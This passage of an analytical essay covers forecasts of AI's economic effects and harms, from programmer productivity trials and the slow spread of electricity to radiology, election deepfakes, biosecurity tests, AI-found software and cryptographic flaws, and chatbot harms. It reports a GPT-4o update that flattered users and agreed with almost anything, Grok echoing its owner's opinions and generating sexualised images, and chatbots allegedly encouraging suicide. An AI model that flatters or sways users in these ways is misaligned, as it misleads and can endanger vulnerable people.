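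The 7% is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's figure, which is a tenth as large. Acemoglu's ten years began when he wrote, whereas Goldman's begin only after AI is in widespread use. In a later forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. The bank assumes that AI could ultimately automate about 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies, which is close to Acemoglu's 20%. Goldman and Acemoglu disagree more about how many of those tasks firms will find worth automating, and how much firms will gain.

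Other economists have used Acemoglu's formula to get large estimates. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it with different inputs and reached very different conclusions. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible for each year, rather than for the whole decade, which would compound to about 7.3% over ten years.

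In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the US by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied that AI would raise GDP by 8% by 2030.

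The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI, published the paper. The paper's scenarios show what would follow from an assumption about capability, but they don't estimate how likely that assumption is. The assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference between half a point and 15%.

### What happened when programmers used AI

The best field evidence comes from programming, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that American developers produce.

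METR's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed programmers by 19%. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't inflate AI's effect by splitting one job into several. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

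The trial tested AI in a difficult setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. A more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One avoided tasks that took two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

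Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much.

People tend to overstate AI's benefits when asked directly. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how much developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed.

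A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave only about 15%, but they may count some of AI's effect as part of the general trend. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but people who were getting more done may have used AI more.

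The gain had drawbacks. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer each month. The typical pull request grew larger, so the developers didn't reach the target just by splitting up their work. He and his colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the average company, because this company strongly supported AI and set no limit on its use. That could be right for early 2026, but it is little help in predicting what companies will gain from later models.

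### From code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the work of more than 100,000 developers from lines of code to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

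| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. App stores have also received more new apps since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people take time to find them. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

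People still have to review the code, decide what to build and prepare each release. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck across 718 firms. After those firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. With that value, the formula given earlier for AI research limits the speed-up to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26 times. This limit holds only while people do half of the tasks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

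### Why electricity took forty years

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, along with the reorganisation this requires. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described a slow case, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took about another 20 years to reach half.

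A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, so they saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s.

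An economist who studied electric factories in 1900 would have measured the savings from replacing an engine, and an upper bound on electricity's economic impact based on those savings would have been far too low. One study found a similar pattern in software. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the difference.

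Reorganisation can even make productivity appear to fall at first, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day, then assigns ten workers to redesign its procedures around AI. Output drops to 90 units, and the statistics record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the new procedures as output. Two years later, all 100 workers are back in production and make 120 units a day. The statistics then show a large rise in productivity, although part of the gain comes from the earlier redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

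The J-curve can also be used to excuse disappointing results, because a technology that will never achieve much starts slowly too. Weak productivity figures support the J-curve explanation only if firms are paying for reorganisation, for example by retraining staff.

### A better scan reader and a shortage of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and ten years have now passed.

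AI has become very useful for reading some scans. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to read breast scans detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. The trial tested radiologists with AI, so it doesn't show that AI can replace them.

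Demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reports in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors.

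If AI cut all image reading by the 44% seen in the Swedish trial, a radiologist who spends 36% of the day on it would save about 16% of the day. A hospital whose patients needed 2% more radiology each year would use up that saving in about nine years. The saving could run out sooner if scans became cheaper and doctors ordered more of them.

Hinton was much more wrong about radiologists' jobs than about AI's ability to read scans. But the 2025 hiring figures don't set an upper bound on later job losses. If regulators allowed AI to read most scans without a doctor, the saving could become much larger, and hospitals might need fewer radiologists.

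### The figures in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). AI companies' revenue had already exceeded the forecasts for 2025. Acemoglu's upper bound of 0.7% of the US economy would be worth more than $200 billion a year. Revenue isn't a direct test of this bound, because OpenAI has customers all over the world and they gain only the value they get beyond what they pay.

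Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. It can't show whether Acemoglu is right, because his bound is only about 0.07 percentage points a year and productivity growth varies by much more than that for other reasons. Goldman's forecast boost of nearly 1.5 points doesn't start until AI is in widespread use, and it seems not to have arrived yet, since it would leave only about 0.6 points of growth from everything else.

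In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on data up to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing so much in AI. That growth isn't evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it.

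The clearest job losses are in a few occupations. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call centres around the world employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline ended more than a decade of growth and began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots arrived. AI is a plausible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. But in the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times in November.

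Job losses may also come late. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have usually waited for recessions to make automation-related layoffs (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, low unemployment during an investment boom is weak evidence of how many jobs AI can already do.

### Will institutions keep setting the pace?

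In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they call both "normal" technologies despite how much they changed society.

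According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies instead expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. Some of these executives predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues note that some of the industry's strongest critics share the assumption about superintelligence and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, so the whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. If regulators then found a safe way to halve the testing time, the process would take three years less. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to look for such changes instead of treating the six years as fixed, and to make society more resilient.

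Some bottlenecks consist of work that AI can learn to do, and these can disappear quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't withdraw changes more often than before. But people increasingly approved code without comment, and some faults may take longer to find.

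AI companies may be an example of rapid change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But an AI company can rewrite its own procedures in a week and its engineers want to use the product, whereas a hospital needs the agreement of doctors, insurers and regulators. A smarter model also can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

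New firms could avoid some of this resistance, as new factories did with electricity. A company founded in 2026 has no old procedures to defend and can hire people who have always worked with AI. It still has to obey the law and win customers from older firms, a process that may be slow in medicine and banking but quick in software.

Delays of this kind can support an upper bound on AI's effect by a given date, but not on its eventual effect. If a drug enters six years of trials in January 2027, it won't reach ordinary patients before 2033 unless regulators change the rules, however good the models become. This reasoning sets no limit on how many such drugs patients might be taking by 2050.

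## How have forecasts of harm turned out?

Slow institutions hold back some of AI's harms as well as its benefits, but fraudsters can use it without a regulator's approval. People have therefore worried that AI could do serious damage long before it raises measured productivity. Their forecasts have a mixed record. Some of the most feared harms stayed small, some dangerous abilities arrived years earlier than forecast, and several of the clearest harms so far came from uses that got little attention beforehand.

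### GPT-2 and the first big warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write about a page of coherent text, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: generating misleading news, impersonating others online, and automating abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and admitted it wasn't sure this was the right decision.

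Many academics were sure that OpenAI was wrong to hold back GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

OpenAI then published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and looked for misuse after each one. By November 2019 it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and released the full model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so holding back the full model was no longer achieving much. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI hadn't found any who did.

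In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, to argue that the caution over the model was unreasonable. He still thinks GPT-2 harmed nobody, even after anyone could download it, but he now says he was right "for the wrong reasons". In his view, GPT-2 was too incompetent to do any damage, and the people who worried about its successors had a point. OpenAI also expected, in August 2019, that the problems of large models would grow over time.

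Phishing was on OpenAI's 2019 list of possible harms. The warning was early, but the threat has since become much more realistic. In March 2025 Carlini cited research in which phishing messages written with LLMs worked significantly better than standard templates. Models had also become about 100 times cheaper in three years. A criminal who used to spend hours researching each victim could hand that work to a model, so it was becoming worthwhile to target people with little money.

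### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Large parts of the world were about to vote, and anyone could now make a fake recording of a politician.

Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. AI would make false content more plentiful, they wrote, but the internet already held far more of it than anyone could read, and most people saw little because they didn't go looking for it. AI could also make falsehoods more polished, but crude ones had always found an audience. They found little evidence that tailoring messages to each reader made people much easier to persuade.

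The elections mostly supported those who doubted the forecasts of harm from deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed a database of AI-generated election content compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would usually have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI.

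The database contains only fakes that somebody noticed, and counting fakes doesn't show how many votes they changed. The review is good evidence that AI didn't flood the 2024 elections with deception, but weaker evidence that no single well-timed fake made a difference.

What has changed since is that far more people now put their questions directly to a chatbot. The argument from 2023 was about content that people have to come across and choose to believe, and it doesn't carry over easily to a source they have already decided to consult. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The conversations shifted opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. (The participants had agreed to take part in the conversations,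 so the effect on ordinary voters may be much smaller.)

Chatbots also give their owners an unusual kind of influence. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok searched for Musk's opinion and repeated it when people asked about Israel and Palestine. Its developers said this was unintended and that they had fixed it. If the owner of a more popular chatbot did the same on purpose, hundreds of millions of people could receive one person's views, and a database of deepfakes would not record it.

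### The virology test

Forecasts about biological weapons went wrong in the opposite direction, at least at first. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

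The institute then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to OpenAI's o3, they found that AI had reached it by April 2025. AI Digest's respondents made a similar mistake in thinking OpenAI was unlikely to raise its own rating for biological and related dangers that year.

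Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now 1.5%. But an LLM may do well on a test about laboratory work without helping people do that work, and later that year a randomised trial measured how much LLMs helped. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use only the internet, while the rest could also use LLMs, including some models whose biological safeguards had been removed.

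Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of each group would complete the three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

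The percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that LLMs nearly doubled a novice's chances, but it does rule out anything close to the 27% that forecasters expected. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts.

Before they saw the trial's result, these forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. By then models had already passed the virology test that an earlier panel had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because the panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but it suggests that people change their estimates less when an ability arrives than they said they would. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept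 them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

The trial doesn't set an upper bound on how much later models could help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The novices therefore failed partly because they lacked practical skill and partly because of bad advice, and the second cause is disappearing. Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect only slow change. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial is a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. I would not plan around those numbers, given how the forecasts for the virology test turned out.

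### Hacking and cryptography

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would get better at hacking, as their forecasts for the Cybench contests showed. In November 2025 Carlini, a computer security researcher, expected that LLMs would "soon" be able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. According to New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious flaws of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already needed to consider two different rates for how fast models' hacking ability was doubling, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both.

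Official forecasts were more guarded. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, so this was not a firm upper bound. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely". Six months later Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. People still made the main decisions, so the campaign doesn't refute the NCSC's forecast, but it came close to doing so within the first quarter of the forecast period.

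The newest and most surprising case came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which governments adopted because a future quantum computer could break the older ones. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The companies haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet judge how much damage an attacker could do.

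In March 2025 Carlini mentioned a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, as an example of something so obviously bad that he preferred to discuss more ordinary dangers. As far as outsiders know, the December findings fall well short of that. But mathematical attacks on working cryptography went from an extreme example to the subject of a joint press statement in only 21 months.

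In both biology and hacking, models gained an ability earlier than forecast. But no epidemic followed the virology result, and nobody has reported an attack that uses the new cryptographic weaknesses.

### Harms that few people forecast

OpenAI's 2019 announcement listed "more capable dialogue agents" as a benefit. Some of the most serious harms to individuals since then have come from such agents.

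People could have foreseen that some users would become attached to chatbots or develop delusions. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a very simple program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how quickly they became attached to it. He later wrote that short exposure to such a program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people. Few warnings about LLMs followed this up, and most were about attackers, who aren't involved in this kind of harm.

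In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was meant to give it more personality. The updated model praised users and agreed with almost anything they said, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. This came partly from training on which answers people prefer, since people tend to prefer praise. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Someone who has started to believe that strangers are following them, or that they have made a world-changing discovery, needs someone who will disagree. A flattering chatbot can strengthen the belief instead, and it is available at any hour.

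Later that year the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. Carlini, who describes their evidence as "pretty damning", reports that seven more lawsuits with similar allegations followed in November. OpenAI responded to the first lawsuit by saying its model was safe in almost all conversations. That may well be true, but even a small failure rate would affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9% of them, it would still fail 1,200 people a week.

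Many of those 1.2 million people would have been suicidal even without ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of it, so the number isn't a count of the harm that ChatGPT has caused. Nobody has good figures for the size of either group.

The same problem affects research on AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, from 404 Media, describes a Gallup survey published in November 2026 of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

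Loneliness may lead people to use AI companions, so a link between the two doesn't show that companions make people lonely. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI, and that half of them try a companion, compared with 29% of other young people. About 33% of all young people would then use one, as in the survey. About 30% of users would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, even though AI had made nobody lonelier. The gap could remain even if companions had made some users feel better. A third factor, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both loneliness and AI use. To find out whether companions cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign them at random, or at least follow the same people from before they started using them. The survey also found that about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI had not replaced human friends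 for most of them.

Forecasters' neglect of sexualised images of real people was a different kind of oversight, because the harm was already common when they made their forecasts. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were non-consensual pornography. Yet public warnings about deepfakes were mostly about deception. In an announcement that year, for example, OpenAI said that deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. Scepticism does little to help a schoolgirl whose classmates share a picture of her that they know is fake.

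The tools have since become much easier to use. In January 2026, after users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

### Why harm is harder to bound than ability

Testers can measure a model's ability by repeating a task and counting the successes, but harm also depends on how people use the model, which changes as they learn. Criminals who broke into a computer used to encrypt the files and demand a ransom. Carlini expected LLMs to let them search every file for blackmail material instead, and by November 2025 some malware had begun to do this. An upper bound on harm based on how many people keep backups would have missed this change, because backups don't protect against blackmail.

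Safeguards also change the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the AI was equally capable but the models had stronger protection against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen their customers and orders. Forecasting harm therefore partly requires predicting what companies and legislators will do, and people have predicted politics less accurately than benchmark scores.

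It is also hard to tell how much harm a safeguard has prevented. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying biological research. It is unclear whether any of the five would have ended in disaster.

A good warning can look mistaken because people acted on it. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can't be scored once somebody has acted. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans, and the US government wants others to hurry too. If everyone switches and no attack ever comes, some people will say the danger was exaggerated.

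The worst harms are also too rare to show a trend. It would take about 200 years without a large human-caused epidemic to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1.5%. Ten years without one are 97% likely if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% likely if it is 1.5%, so they would barely help to distinguish the two risks. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk from other evidence. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of similar events. It estimates that if AI helped another 10% of science graduates both to make a complex pathogen and to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That average implies about 1.4 million deaths in one year out of every 118, and none from this cause in the others.

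More common harms do leave records, but people can misread them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. That count could rise because of more harm, more use of AI or more journalists looking for stories.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI, as the director of national intelligence blamed it on hurried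 repairs of software flaws that AI had found. Organisations are rushing to fix such flaws, and hurried repairs can break things. It is hard to say whether that counts as a harm from AI or as a side effect of preventing one.

### "It hasn't happened" and "it can be done"

People who think the danger is overblown often reason that if a harm were going to occur, it would have occurred by now. This reasoning is fairly reliable for harms that have had many chances to occur and that people would notice. For example, dozens of countries voted in 2024 without widespread AI deception, which is good reason to expect a similar result in another election with the same tools. The reasoning is unreliable when the tools are improving, as Carlini learned from GPT-2, and it is hardly any use for predicting rare disasters.

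The opposite inference, that harm will follow once a model has a dangerous ability, has been wrong at least as often. Models matched expert virologists on a test, yet gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory a few months later. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between such test scores and real danger. Carlini has heard that a trained biologist could probably already make a dangerous virus, but such people almost never do. He worries that AI could give people the skill without the years of training that usually teach them why they shouldn't use it.

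An ability is most likely to lead to harm when many people want to misuse it, each attempt takes little effort, and success is obvious. Fraud and hacking meet all three conditions. Carlini reports that on a benchmark of about 1,000 programs with known flaws, the best model originally found about 13% of the flaws, but by November 2025 a newer one found 66% in thirty attempts. He considers thirty attempts a fair test of what an attacker could do. By contrast, very few people want to start an epidemic, and they would have few chances to practise and couldn't easily tell whether a step had succeeded.

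### Weighing present and future harms together

Researchers who study existing harms have often argued with those who study possible catastrophes. Carlini compares them to two groups protesting outside a coal-fired power station: local people who object to the soot, and others who have travelled there because of climate change. Both groups have valid concerns about the same power station, and neither concern weakens the other.

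Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that it shouldn't detract from more immediate harms, though Carlini reports that Kapoor has since publicly regretted the word "detract". Carlini accepts that the field would have to choose between present harms and extinction risk if it had a fixed number of safety researchers who could work equally well on anything. But people have different skills, and he would rather recruit from the much larger group who are making models more capable. By his rough count, about 80% of the papers at the 2025 conference where he spoke were about making models more capable.

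How much weight future harms deserve depends on how good models will become. Carlini would advise against working on the more speculative dangers if he knew that LLMs would stop improving within a year, but would give those dangers much more attention if he knew that LLMs would be able to do everything people can do within two years. He thinks both futures are plausible and can't say which will happen.

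The record so far supports Carlini's main point that both existing harms and possible catastrophes need attention. Someone who had looked only at existing harms in early 2025 would have been unprepared for the cryptographic weaknesses, while a focus on catastrophes alone would have missed the risk to a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot. Carlini thinks that, for now, most work on either kind of harm also helps with the other, but he doesn't expect this always to be true. For example, requiring every computer chip to report its calculations to a government would make it much harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but it would also make it much easier to spy on everyone who owns a computer.

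## How should a forecaster state such wide uncertainty?

Carlini can't say how good LLMs will become, but even a forecaster this unsure can express the uncertainty in numbers that later events can prove wrong. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) gives readers practice with about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers answer half with a probability and the rest with a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer.

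### Ranges that can't all be right

One question asked what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone with no idea could have answered "0 to 100", which can't be wrong. But Carlini (2025) found that the ranges people gave were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the true value, whatever it turned out to be.

Suppose three people forecast the same quantity, each with 90% confidence, and give ranges of 10 to 30, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90. The ranges don't overlap, so at least two people will be wrong, and their average chance of being right is at most one in three. We can therefore tell that the group is overconfident before the outcome is known, though not which members are.

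A forecaster is calibrated if, over many questions, their 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. One question with scattered answers might be a fluke, but Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the quiz. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. (Carlini preferred the person who answered $2 billion to $20 trillion.)

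Some of the programming forecasts were probably wrong on the day people made them, because their ranges ended below 50% and Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could already have beaten half the field in some contest. Other people left out unlikely events. On a question about self-driving cars, fewer ranges included zero than Carlini expected. He thought there was probably more than a 5% chance that something would go badly wrong and governments would ban the cars. A 90% interval leaves out only 5% at each end, so it should have included zero.

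People can do better than this. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave 90% intervals, and Alexander found only one miss, where they had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

### Scoring an interval

A good scoring rule has to penalise both wrong answers and uninformative ones. The standard penalty for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so a lower score is better. The table applies this rule to invented forecasts of the best FrontierMath score by September 2026, which turned out to be 94%.

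| 90% interval | Width | Distance outside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 64 | 1,300 |
| 60 to 90 | 30 | 4 | 110 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 to 95 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 85 to 97 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A narrow interval that contains the true value scores best. The forecaster who said 10 to 30 would have scored far better by admitting complete ignorance. The one who said 60 to 90 missed by only four points and scored about as well as someone who knew nothing.

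With a penalty of 20 points for each point by which the outcome misses the range, honesty is the best strategy. Lowering the top of the range by one point always reduces the width by one point, but it adds 20 points of penalty if the outcome is higher. These effects balance on average when the chance of a higher outcome is one in 20. A forecaster therefore does best by putting the top of the range where they think the outcome has a 5% chance of being higher, and the bottom where they think it has a 5% chance of being lower.

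### Scoring a probability

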